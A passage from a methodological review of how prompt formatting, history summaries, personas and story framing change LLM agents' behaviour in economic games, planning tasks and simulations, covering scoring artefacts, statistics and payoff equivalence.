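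This error has already produced false findings. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, re-examined their own study of 1,855 games among seven models. They had limited each completion to 1,024 tokens, and some reasoning models used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the program recorded these empty replies as defections, including 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. Recorded cooperation across all models fell to 76% during the game, but among valid replies it stayed between 89% and 95%.

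Other defaults in the same study made models look better. In an auction, the program replaced unusable bids with the bid that game theory recommends, so a model that had returned nothing appeared to bid perfectly. In a bluffing game, the default was never to bluff. As these defaults accumulated, the average bluffing rate drifted towards a theoretical target, and the first release of the paper reported this as convergence. Even models whose own replies were fine had their ratings in the bluffing game rise by 43 to 176 points, because they had been beating opponents whose moves the program had made up.

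These failures differed between models, not between renderings, but the same mechanism could produce differences between renderings. If one layout led a model to reason for longer, the model would reach the token limit more often and appear to defect more. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), three models often gave unparsable answers, and the type of prompt affected how often they did so, to varying degrees. Some of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unparsable answers were refusals to call a person good or bad on so little information. A more flexible parser couldn't extract a verdict from a refusal, and a researcher who drops refusals discards part of the model's behaviour.

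The problem can also be negligible. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) logged failures and excluded them from the analysis. They occurred in fewer than 1% of trials for every model and game, so handling them differently could change the cooperation rate in a single-decision game by no more than about one percentage point.

### Too few runs and too many comparisons

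Chance can also produce a false format effect, even when every reply is readable. If an agent cooperates half the time under each of two renderings, a test with thirty calls per rendering will still show a gap of 20 percentage points or more about one time in six.

Repeated games make a sample look larger than it is. Thirty ten-round games between two agents contain 600 moves. If the moves were independent, a cooperation rate of 50% would have a standard error of 2 points. But if each game settled at once into complete cooperation or complete defection, there would be only thirty independent observations, and the standard error would be about 9 points. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* accounts for this by resampling whole pairs of players to compute its confidence intervals.

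Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical runs either. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) cites experiments that repeated the same classification prompt 30 to 50 times and found that 8–12% of the labels changed between runs. Tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can change which token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores.

Choosing the largest of many differences makes this worse. Suppose a researcher tries ten renderings with 100 independent calls each, and the true cooperation rate is 50% under all ten. The highest measured rate will exceed the lowest by about 15 points on average. If the researcher repeats this with several models and reports the most sensitive one, the expected gap is larger. The spreads that Sclar and colleagues reported are also differences between the best and worst formats, so they would be above zero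 even if formats only flipped answers at random. However, chance can't explain gaps of 70 points.

The payoff-scaling study shows how to test such a range. It multiplied all the payoffs in a Prisoner's Dilemma by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and subtracted the lowest cooperation rate from the highest. Chance alone can make this range positive, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels among pairs of players 2,000 times to see how large a range chance would produce. All five models still showed an effect after this correction for selecting the highest and lowest rates. Even the smallest range, 8.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, was larger than almost all of the shuffled ones (p = 0.0025).

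### Studies in which rewording mattered less

Some recent studies find that rewording has less effect than the factor of interest. Çelebi and Penczynski asked GPT 5.4, GPT 5.4-nano and two Qwen 3.5 models to classify messages from economics experiments as promises or empty talk, or by the writer's depth of strategic reasoning. They compared five layouts of the instructions, from headed bullet lists to plain text. They also added and removed a role for the model and a sentence describing the task. The models returned JSON, and the program read the label directly from it, so loose string matching couldn't affect the results.

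They made each change both to a minimal prompt, with one-line instructions, and to the full codebook that human annotators had used. Their published proportions imply these counts of significant changes in accuracy (p < 0.001) across the four models:

| Change | Minimal prompt | Full codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 12 of 48 comparisons | 2 of 48 |
| Role or task description | 18 of 36 comparisons | 4 of 36 |

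With the full codebook, three of the four significant effects in the bottom row were GPT 5.4's. Each of these three was about 3 points and came from the sentence that named the type of experiment, which arguably adds content. Content mattered far more than presentation. On one set of strategic-reasoning messages, GPT 5.4's accuracy rose from 47.4% with the minimal prompt to 81.3% with the codebook.

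For capable models with detailed instructions, this is good evidence that layout hardly affects accuracy. It doesn't support the claim that sensitivity comes from scoring, though. With the minimal prompt, a quarter of the layout comparisons showed significant effects that were not caused by parsing, including three for GPT 5.4. Çelebi and Penczynski call such brittleness an artefact of thin prompts or small models, which differs from Hua and colleagues' explanation. Çelebi and Penczynski's statistical test also measures only whether one prompt gets more messages right than another. If a new layout corrected twenty labels and made twenty correct ones wrong, the test would detect no difference.

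A second comparison comes from research on simulated participants, in which models answer as if they were the human subjects of published experiments. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, scored how far the simulated results led to the same conclusions as the human ones. They compared four agent designs: no description of the participant, an instruction to act as a human participant, that instruction plus demographic details, and all of this plus a life story. They then wrote the demographic version in three ways, changing the role sentence, the task instructions and the layout of the details. The gaps between the highest and lowest scores, in percentage points, were:

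| Model and human study | Three wordings | Four agent designs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, anchoring | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, drinking norms | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, anchoring | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, drinking norms | 13.3 | 24.4 |

The agent design mattered more in every row, but the evidence is thin, covering only two models and two human studies. The range of four random scores also tends to be about a fifth larger than the range of three, which accounts for much of the gap in the first row. And 13.3 points isn't small on this benchmark, where adding demographic details to the role instruction raised the score by an average of 3.4 points across all models and studies. A researcher who tested that addition only on DeepSeek V3.2 and the drinking study could easily mistake the effect of a wording change for an improvement from the demographic details.

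The score also measures agreement with human findings, not how often agents choose each answer, so two wordings could produce quite different answers and still get the same score.

### Clearly stated choices

Flexible scoring can credit a correct answer given in an unexpected form. In a game, for example, it can count "I'll work with them" as cooperation. But if the agent plainly chooses Defect under one rendering of the prompt and Cooperate under another, a flexible scorer will record the same two actions as a strict one. Ye and colleagues measured choices of this kind.

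Pechon-Elkins and Chun's audit includes a useful test of whether reported sensitivity is an artefact of measurement, because a large effect remained after they removed a measurement error. In their bluffing game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high, and can challenge the other player's claim. They described the game as a story about claims and challenges, as a formal mechanism, and as a bare list of payoffs. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played ten games against themselves with each description.

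The first release of the paper reported no bluffing at all with the formal and bare descriptions. That was a bug. The analysis code looked for past rounds in a log field that these two versions left empty, and it returned zero instead of a missing value. The corrected rates, for players holding a 3 or lower, are:

| Model | Story | Formal | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |
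| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |

The bug produced a false 59-point drop for Claude Haiku 4.5 and hid a rise of almost 60 points for GPT-4o-mini, so measurement errors can hide real sensitivity as well as create false sensitivity. Failed parsing can't explain the corrected rise, because none of the 1,200 moves was empty or unreadable. Ten games per description is a small sample, but each rate is based on about 100 decisions, and the gap is more than ten times its estimated standard error. Even if dependence between rounds made the true standard error three times as large, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap.

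The cause of the rise is less clear. The story was the only version that used the word "bluff", with a worked example, and the only one that didn't show the range of permitted claims again each round. GPT-4o-mini's choices really changed, but because of these differences, the change may not be due to framing alone.

Robustness on benchmarks also may not carry over to choices. A question with a right answer gives a capable model an answer to converge on however the prompt presents it, and a detailed codebook does the same for classification. A Prisoner's Dilemma prompt can state every rule and payoff and still leave the choice open, so a small influence from the rendering may change it. This plausibly explains why the two literatures disagree, but neither Hua and colleagues nor Çelebi and Penczynski tested choices of this kind.

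Among results on agents, measurement error is most plausible as an explanation for small shifts reported without failure counts. GPT-5.2's 6.2-point drop in cooperation between two layouts of the game history was statistically significant, but unreadable replies recorded as defections could have caused it. If one such false defection ends cooperation for the rest of a game, failures on fewer than 1% of moves would be enough. Measurement error is a much less plausible explanation for GPT-5.2's 75-point drop between prose and bulleted personas, which would require failures on about 22% of moves under the same assumption. The argument doesn't apply to GPT-4o-mini's bluffing, because every reply was readable.

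## The case that the rendering is part of the agent

Some changes in behaviour, such as GPT-4o-mini's bluffing, remain after researchers correct the scoring. On a third view, these changes are real but are not distortions. A model does only a limited amount of computation before it chooses an action. If a rendering states a quantity that the model would otherwise have to calculate, or puts related facts next to each other, the model has less left to do. On this view, the model and the rendering together make up the agent, so changing the rendering changes the agent, much as a clerk given a table of logarithms becomes a different calculator.

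Researchers who design automatic controllers already treat the description of the current state as part of the design. Wong and colleagues take from that field the principle that you can judge a description only by running the controller that will use it, and that the best description depends on both the task and the controller. On this view, format effects are something to measure and use, like the effects of a larger model or a longer memory.

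The argument is easiest to check where someone can say exactly what work a rendering does. A traffic game comes close to that.

### Eight reports of the same traffic

In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds. The researchers took the game from a laboratory experiment with people and ran it in two versions.

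In the first version, drivers choose between an upper and a lower route. Each route costs 210 points plus 10 for every driver on it, and a driver's payoff is 400 minus that cost. The game is in equilibrium when nine drivers take each route. Each driver's cost is then 300 points, and no driver can lower it by switching alone.

The second version adds a free bridge between the two routes. A driver who crosses it loses 10 points for every car on the first stretch and 10 for every car on the last, but avoids the fixed 210. With 18 drivers, each can lose at most 180 points on the last stretch, so the bridge always saves an individual driver at least 30. But when all 18 take it, each loses 360, more than they would without the bridge. This is Braess's paradox, and it resembles mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

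The researchers varied the record of earlier rounds in three ways. An agent saw either its own past routes alone or those plus the number of drivers on each route. It saw either its payoff or its *regret*, which is how many more points the best route would have earned, given what the others did. It received either a full transcript or a summary. In the transcript, each round's result arrives as a new chat message, with the agent's own replies in between. The summary lists every round's results in one message and leaves out the replies.

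These choices combine into eight renderings. The table gives the average number of drivers, out of 18, who took the bridge:

| What each agent saw | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff and everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoff and own route only | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret and own route only | 17.5 | 17.7 |

In equilibrium, all 18 take it. The people in the original experiment averaged 14.8, and two standard learning algorithms averaged 13.8 and 13.9. So the same model can look far less rational than people or slightly more rational, depending on how a program reports the past.

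Averaged over the other two choices, showing regret instead of payoff added 5.7 drivers to the bridge, giving a summary instead of a transcript added 5.4, and hiding other drivers' routes added 4.1. These effects don't add up because at most 18 drivers can take the bridge. When agents saw only their own routes and regret, nearly all of them took the bridge even with a transcript, so a summary could add very few more.

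### Information or form?

Hiding the other drivers' routes is mostly a content change. It also conflicts with the instructions, which came from the human experiment and said that the number of drivers on each route would be given after every round. Agents in half of the conditions never received those numbers.

The payoff and regret versions of the prompt are content-equivalent for agents who saw everyone's routes, because those agents can calculate both their payoff and their regret from the number of drivers on each route and the cost rules in the prompt. Yet replacing payoff with regret raised the number of bridge drivers from 4.7 to 9.9 with the transcript and from 10.9 to 17.4 with the summary.

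This is good evidence that a rendering can do part of the agent's computation. Because the bridge is always cheapest, a driver who takes it always has a regret of zero. An agent shown payoffs must work out what the other routes would have cost, but an agent shown regrets only has to notice the zeros. In principle, an agent needs no history, because the cost rules alone imply that the bridge is cheaper. GPT-4o often failed to act on that reasoning, and the regret figures compensated for this failure.

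Transcripts and summaries both contain the results of every round, so the choice between them mainly changes the form of that information. In the version without a bridge, this choice had a large effect on crowding. About 15% of agents took the less crowded route when they had transcripts, compared with 40% when they had summaries and 50% in equilibrium. The typical split was therefore roughly 15 to 3 with transcripts and 11 to 7 with summaries. The average driver pays 340 points in a 15–3 split and about 304 in an 11–7 split.

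Averages over the whole game can hide this completely. When the prompt included transcripts, payoffs and everyone's routes, the crowd swung back and forth between the two roads, but the roads carried 9.03 and 8.97 drivers on average, which looks like a perfect equilibrium.

Agents changed route less often in both versions of the game when they were given summaries or shown only their own routes. Showing agents their regret reduced switching when there was a bridge, but not consistently without one. This fits the idea that regret directly indicates the best route, since without the bridge neither route is better in the long run.

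The researchers suggest that transcripts made agents react too strongly to the latest round. One agent saw heavy traffic on the upper route, predicted that other drivers would switch to the lower one, and switched to it too. Eighteen copies of a model that reason this way will tend to move together. But this evidence is anecdotal, because the researchers drew their explanations from one agent's last reply in one game per condition. The transcript also contained the agent's earlier reasoning, so its effect may come from that reasoning and not from the layout. Testing a transcript without the agent's replies would separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the layout.

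The study recommends giving agents summaries, regret and only their own routes, because they then play closest to equilibrium. Designers don't always want equilibrium play, so treating the rendering as a design choice requires stating its purpose. When there is a bridge, every driver is worse off at equilibrium than in an even split without it. A researcher who wants to simulate people should probably choose the summary with payoffs and own routes, since it produces 15.9 bridge drivers, the closest result to the 14.8 among humans.

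### Why no format suits every model

Wong and colleagues tested models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of task. The first was the Tower of Hanoi with three disks. The second was Messenger, where the agent has to fetch a message and bring it to a goal while avoiding an enemy, and the descriptions use changing synonyms for the message, goal and enemy. The third was BabyAI, a grid world with tasks such as opening a door or picking up an object. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a completed task.

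In the Tower of Hanoi, they described the same position in sentences, as a dictionary and as a matrix:

| Model | Sentences | Dictionary | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| LLaVA 7B | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Sentences were the safest choice, and the largest model lost more than half its score without them. DeepSeek-R1 did better with the dictionary, although the gain was not statistically significant over ten runs. Wong and colleagues credit such gains to a model's training on code, which is plausible, but they did not test this by varying any model's training.

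In Messenger, a grid of symbols lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.58 to 0.39. The grid showed positions compactly but removed words that the agents needed, so they often failed to connect the symbols with the roles in the manual and confused the enemy, the message and the goal.

The team also replaced the history with a summary. Unlike the summary in the traffic game, this one could lose facts, because the model rewrote it after every move in at most 25 tokens. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the current position contains everything a player needs, the summary raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.46 to 0.70. In Messenger, the same model's score rose from 0.53 to 1.00, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.28 to 0.22, a drop that chance could explain. Some Messenger summaries mentioned that objects were nearby but left out how far away they were.

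The sizes of these effects are uncertain because scores for what appears to be the same set-up differ widely within the paper. Qwen3-VL 32B with summaries scored 0.98 on the Tower of Hanoi in one comparison and 0.65 in another, a gap larger than most of the reported format effects. Either some unreported setting changed or batches of five to ten runs vary more than the error estimates suggest. Comparisons within a single batch are safer but still need repeating.

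### Computation the model has to do itself

If a good rendering helps by doing part of the agent's work, a program that does that work perfectly should help most. Wong and colleagues tested this twice and got opposite results.

In one Tower of Hanoi condition, the simulator wrote the summary, so it always gave the correct position and goal. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.35 with the full history, 0.49 with its own summaries and 0.57 with the simulator's. Llama 3.1 8B improved in the same order. The smallest model, LLaVA-Phi3, fell from 0.20 with the full history to 0.00 with the simulator's summary, so it apparently couldn't use a compressed description.

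When Qwen2.5-VL 7B was asked to draw a map out of keyboard characters before choosing a move in BabyAI, its score on the picking-up task rose from 0.24 to 0.68. It scored 0.16 when a program supplied a correct map instead.

The second result complicates this view, because it means that a rendering with more of the answer in it does not necessarily produce a better agent. Wong and colleagues conclude that drawing the map helps because it makes the model reason about each object in turn. They also note that the program's map may have used symbols and a layout unfamiliar to the model. The regret figures in the traffic game were useful partly because GPT-4o could read them without further work.

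### The route to the information

A program can also change how information reaches the agent. Many agents now save long tool outputs to a file and open the file only when they need it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of this on agents that ran PHREEQC, a water-chemistry simulator. The agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions on topics such as the acidity of a solution after a reaction. In one condition, the simulator's full report appeared in the conversation, up to 100,000 characters. In the other, the agent received a table of contents and could open any part of the report.

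To isolate the effect, the researchers took GPT-5.2's recorded runs on 131 questions with numerical answers and stopped each one after its first successful simulation. They then continued each run from the same history three times in each condition. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% correctly with the report in the conversation and 61.8% with the table of contents, a difference of 9.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 14.5).

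The recorded actions explain most of the loss. An agent can ask the simulator to write selected values to a second file, which gives more digits than the report. With the table of contents, GPT-5.2 did not open the report in 60% of runs and usually read its own file instead. On one question, the report gave the correct answer, 2.751, and GPT-5.1's own file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the extra digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750. In 35 cases where cutting off digits and rounding led to different options, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong one 26 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which usually opened the report, made this mistake once in 35 cases.

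Zhang and colleagues tested whether the errors came from poor rounding or from the choice of file by trying an instruction that should fix each. When told to round correctly, GPT-5.2 still cut off the digits in 17 of 25 such cases. When the prompt named the report as the authoritative source, the agent always consulted it, and its accuracy returned to the level it had reached with the report in the conversation.

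The table of contents does not give the agent the same content as the report, because the agent has to take another step to see the values. So the experiment is evidence more about the agent's whole set-up than about layout. The 9.4 points also depend on questions whose wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit. But the study gives the third view important support, because it finds a cause for the effect, uses that cause to predict which change will remove it, and tests the prediction.

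It also found that GPT-5.4 had nearly the same accuracy in both conditions, even though it ignored the report in 42% of runs with the table of contents. In those runs, its simulations produced the correct value more often, which offset its errors in reading that value. When the prompt named the report, the model's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.6%.

### The best format for a table

Ordinary software depends on the format of its data. Megagon Labs' *Representation Matters More Than You Think in LLM Systems* describes a test that merged several columns of a table into running text without changing the content. The performance of systems that answer questions through SQL, a language for querying databases, fell by 30 to 45%. SQL works on columns, so the columns are part of how such a system functions. Language models that read the table directly were less sensitive to the change, but they had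 more trouble with long tables and multi-step questions.

Models still differ in the format they handle best. In *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a tool that keeps a prompt's content separate from its style, as web pages do. They used it to test eight inexpensive models on 283 questions about Wikipedia tables. Each model answered every question in 100 styles, drawn at random from about 74,000 combinations of table format, headings and ways of presenting examples.

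Claude 3 Haiku had its highest average accuracy with comma-separated values, GPT-4o-mini with JSON, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with XML. However, most of the leading formats were ahead by very little. DeepSeek V3 scored 80.1% with HTML and 80.0% with JSON, and GPT-4o-mini's gap between JSON and Markdown was less than one point. These results are fair evidence that no format is best for every model, but weak evidence about which format to choose for a particular model.

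The range across complete styles was much wider for some models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy ran from 6.0% to 61.8%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 71.7% to 83.0%. If every answer were an independent draw, chance alone could spread 100 styles over as much as 12 percentage points at Gemini's level of accuracy. The spread from chance is probably smaller than that because all the styles used the same questions, but much of Gemini's range may still be noise.

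The researchers also checked whether the ranking of styles stayed the same when they split the questions at random. The average rank correlation (1 means an identical order) was 0.87 for Claude 3 Haiku but only 0.31 for Gemini. A designer could choose a style for Claude 3 Haiku with some confidence, but the best style for Gemini might not be the best on another set of questions. Some of the very low scores may come from answers the scoring program failed to match, as in the benchmarks Hua and colleagues re-examined.

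### What happens inside the model

Renderings would be easier to design if researchers knew why they change what a model does. Researchers can look for reasons in the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers it computes from the prompt while producing its answer. If two renderings of the same situation produce very different hidden states, the model may be treating them as different situations.

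Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, examined this in a text game about household tasks. They wrote each state of the game in four formulations: sections on separate lines, the same sections in another order, sections between tags, and a prose paraphrase. If z_i(s) is the hidden state for game state s in formulation i, they compared two averages:

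different states, same formulation: cos(z_i(s), z_i(s′))

same state, different formulations: cos(z_i(s), z_j(s))

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common. The results for three small models, before any training on the game, are in the first two columns:

| Model | Different states, same formulation | Same state, different formulations | Same state, different formulations, after extra training |
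|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 78M | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Flan-T5 780M | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.94 |

The hidden states grouped by formulation much more than by what was happening in the game. After reinforcement learning on the first formulation alone, both Flan-T5 models completed over 90% of tasks in that formulation, even though their hidden states for different game states still had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The small differences that remained must have carried enough information for the models to choose the right actions.

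The distance between a model's hidden states under different formulations also doesn't determine how the agent will behave. Models trained on only one formulation could lose more than 30 percentage points when tested on another. Training on all four formulations made success rates in the household game similar across them, but the hidden states remained as far apart as before.

The best evidence for a causal role comes from the extra training in the last column. Aissi and colleagues trained the models on tasks in one formulation and added a penalty that made the hidden states for the same game state more similar across all four formulations. On a fifth formulation that no model had seen, the smallest model then succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 77% after ordinary training on all four. The other two models gained 6 and 10 points. The penalty probably helped the agents ignore the format,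 but the models also got better at answering questions about the game, so it may have helped in other ways too.

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, on a maze made of two-way junctions. Some of the junctions are equivalent, because relabelling the moves at one makes their consequences match those at the other. One prompt showed the maze as a tree drawn in keyboard characters, and another listed the same connections pair by pair, as edges.

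When the maze was shown as a drawn tree, equivalent junctions had more similar hidden states than junctions that were only at the same depth, but this was not the case when it was given as an edge list. This fits the idea that a rendering can make structure easier for a model to find, since both descriptions contain the symmetry but the drawing shows it more clearly.

It may not have changed the agent's choices. In both formats, junctions with the same best move also had similar hidden states, so the model may have had what it needed to choose a move without representing the symmetry. Halvagal and colleagues tested one language model on one maze and did not alter the model's hidden states to see whether its moves would change.

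The link from hidden states to choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma is still conjecture. Aissi and colleagues studied models far smaller than current agents, and outside researchers can't inspect the hidden states of GPT-5.2. A bulleted persona probably puts GPT-5.2 in a different internal state from a prose one, but almost any two prompts would differ in this way, and the difference doesn't explain why the bullets led to defection and the table did not.

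### Does this view excuse any result?

A critic may object that no finding can be refuted under the third view. If an agent cooperates under one rendering and defects under another, a researcher can say there were two agents and keep both results.

"GPT-4o agents take the bridge" is true of most agents with regret summaries and false of most agents with payoff transcripts, so the researcher has to narrow the claim to "GPT-4o agents take the bridge when they see a summary of their own past routes and regrets." Another laboratory can repeat the experiment and find that claim wrong. Researchers who make a claim about "the model" therefore have to specify the rendering, just as they specify the model's version.

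Treating the rendering as part of the agent would help readers compare studies. Some earlier experiments on repeated games gave agents their history as tables, and others gave it as chat transcripts. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* notes that these experiments reached conflicting conclusions about how readily models cooperate. Part of the conflict may come from the models and part from the renderings, but the published results don't show how much each contributed.

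Naming the rendering makes a claim accurate, but it doesn't show that the claim holds for other renderings. Most researchers want to learn how agents will behave in untested settings, where another programmer will have written the template. For that, they need results under more than one rendering, whether they hold the third view or treat the template as a source of error.

The view also explains some effects much better than others. Regret figures spare the agent a calculation, and a correct summary of the Tower of Hanoi spares it the work of reconstructing the position. The bulleted persona that lowered GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points did no calculation for the agent. It is also hard to attribute the drop to bullets making the competitive instructions more prominent, because the table should then have lowered cooperation too. Showing past rounds as a table or as a narrative had a far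 smaller effect, even though it changes how easily an agent can read the game. Until someone can predict such results in advance, calling the rendering part of the agent only describes them.

When a product has one fixed template, users will only use the model with that rendering, so the combination is the right thing to test. By the same reasoning, if a developer tests an agent with a prose briefing and then converts the briefing to bullets, the earlier results no longer describe the agent in use.

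## When two briefings say the same thing

A change in behaviour between two briefings counts as an artefact only if both had the same content. A reader must be able to recover the same facts, options and instructions from each.

Researchers who reword a briefing can easily change its content by accident. Facts such as payoffs are simple to copy from one version to another, but it is harder to preserve which instruction matters most or what the text implies about the other player.

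### Equivalent games

For games, part of the definition is exact. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, call a new description of a two-player game *payoff-equivalent* if relabelling the actions is enough to turn one description into the other:

u_i^f(ℓ_1(a_1), ℓ_2(a_2)) = u_i(a_1, a_2)

Here a_1 and a_2 are the two players' actions, and u_i is player i's payoff in the original game. The map ℓ_i pairs each of player i's actions with exactly one action in the new description f, and u_i^f is player i's payoff under that description. The equation must hold for both players and every combination of actions. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also base a robustness score on this definition.

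Renaming "cooperate" and "defect" as Blue and Yellow passes the test if each of the four outcomes still has the same payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten fails it, even though a player who only wants the most points should play both versions the same way. This strictness is useful because the models in the payoff-scaling study played differently when the payoffs were scaled.

The equation covers only actions and payoffs, so two prompts can satisfy it and still give the agent different goals or different information about its opponent. For instance, the prompts that Ye and colleagues used for scripted and two-agent games have the same payoffs but describe the opponent differently. In a game, payoff equivalence is therefore necessary but not sufficient for content equivalence. Personas have no payoffs, so researchers have to compare the words.

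### One persona, word by word

Ye and colleagues call their three persona formats "matched" and attribute GPT-5.2's 75-point drop in cooperation, from prose to bullets, to the representation alone. Their appendix gives the prompts in full, so the phrases can be set side by side:

| Prose | Bullets | Table |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a strategic participant focused on maximizing your long-term payoff" | "Maximize your long-term payoff" | Goal: same words as the bullet |
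| "Study opponent behavior for exploitable patterns" | "Study opponent for exploitable patterns" | Observation focus: same words as the bullet |
| "adjust your strategy to gain advantage" | "Adjust strategy to gain advantage" | Strategy: same words as the bullet |
| "while staying competitive" | "Stay strategic and competitive" | Style: same words as the bullet |

Most of the differences look harmless, but the one in the last row may not be. In the prose, "while staying competitive" only qualifies the instruction before it. In the bullets, being competitive is a separate instruction, equal to maximising payoff. The bullets also instruct the agent to be strategic, whereas the prose only describes it that way.

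This could matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that takes "competitive" to mean finishing ahead of its opponent would try to maximize the difference between their scores. With Ye and colleagues' payoffs, that difference is 0 if both players cooperate or both defect, while a lone defector gains 5 points on the other player. By this measure, defection is the better choice whatever the opponent does, and mutual defection is no worse than mutual cooperation. The bullets give an agent more reason to interpret its task this way than the prose does.

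The table contains the same phrase, yet pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated almost as often with the table as with the prose. This may be because the table labels maximising payoff as the "Goal" and staying competitive as a "Style", which puts competition second, as the prose does. The bullets don't show that ranking. If GPT-5.2 was responding to the ranking, its behaviour changed because the content differed.

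This explanation also fits Claude Haiku 4.5, whose cooperation fell much further with bullets than with the table. It fits Gemini 2.5 Flash only if the labels didn't affect that model, because the table and the bullets lowered its cooperation equally. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 exploited a constant cooperator with the table and not with the prose, since competition comes second in both. The wording probably contributes to some of the results, but it can't explain them all.

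The comparison between bullets and table is the cleaner one, because the four phrases are identical and only the labels, heading and punctuation differ. Against scripted opponents, switching between these two formats, a change most programmers would consider trivial, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 31.8 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by 24.4. The average change was 5.4 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

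Two more personas would show how much of the drop in cooperation from prose to bullets comes from wording and how much from layout. One would split the prose into bullets without changing a word, and the other would be a paragraph made from the bullets' exact phrases. Wording is responsible if the paragraph lowers cooperation as much as the original bullets did, and layout is responsible if the split prose does.

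### A stance as a number or in words

The profiles in Ye and colleagues' social-network simulation differ more obviously. A bulleted profile gives the agent's stance on AI regulation as a number from −2 to 2, with a key that explains each value. A prose profile describes the stance in words, such as "somewhat oppose" for stronger regulation, and omits the key. Both versions require a JSON reply that restates the stance as a number, so an agent with the prose profile has to infer from a bare list of the five permitted values that "somewhat oppose" means −1.

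The simulation keeps every agent's stance fixed, so a wrong number in the reply could not have changed it. But the key could still have affected how agents interpreted their stance. The numbered scale puts −1 one step from undecided and three steps from strong support, distances that the phrase "somewhat oppose" doesn't specify. If the scale led agents to treat the issue more as a matter of opposing sides, that would be consistent with GPT-5.2's agents clustering more strongly when profiles were bulleted.

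This may be wrong, because the agents' feeds showed each post's author, type and text but not the author's stance, so an agent could not simply look for neighbours with the same number. The prose also changed DeepSeek V4 Flash's behaviour in the opposite direction from GPT-5.2's, so the missing key can't have had the same effect on both models. A better-matched prose profile would give the stance in words and as a number, as in "you somewhat oppose stronger regulation (−1 on a scale from −2 to 2)", and repeat the key.

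### The same payoffs in another story

Framing changes are usually deliberate, and their effects can be as large as those of layout. Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 the same games in several social settings, with 300 runs for each combination of model, game and setting. In one setting the players were chief executives at a business meeting, and in another they were friends looking for a compromise. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later read the cooperation rates off the published charts, so the figures are approximate:

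| Game | GPT-4, executives | GPT-4, friends | LLaMa-2, executives | LLaMa-2, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 99% | 3% | 91% |
| Snowdrift | 0% | 99% | 14% | 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 82% | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

In Snowdrift, a player does best by doing the opposite of what the other player does. In Stag Hunt, each player does best by matching the other, and mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff. In Prisoner's Delight, cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting, whatever the other player does.

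The story changed how much GPT-4 responded to the payoffs, as well as how often it cooperated. Among executives, its choices depended heavily on the game, from no cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to complete cooperation in Prisoner's Delight. Among friends, it cooperated at least 99% of the time in all four games, so a researcher who tested only that story would conclude that GPT-4 ignores incentives. GPT-3.5 was less affected, with cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rising from 9% to 32%. All three models are old, so these results show how large a framing effect can be but not how large it is in current agents.

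Stories can also change how agents look for information. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026), in *The Story Shapes the Agent*, built three investigation games with the same four stages and the same types of action. The agent traces a disease outbreak on an island, repairs a company's computer fault or solves a diamond theft. At each step it can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move. The researchers ran 1,890 sessions with LLaMA-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B, using ten personas. The story explained between 5 and 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did.

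GPT-4o, for example, spent 29% of its actions on conversation in the disease game and 6% in the computer game. The computer game has five characters to talk to and the disease game has seven, but if talking scaled with the number of characters, the share would have fallen only to about 20%.

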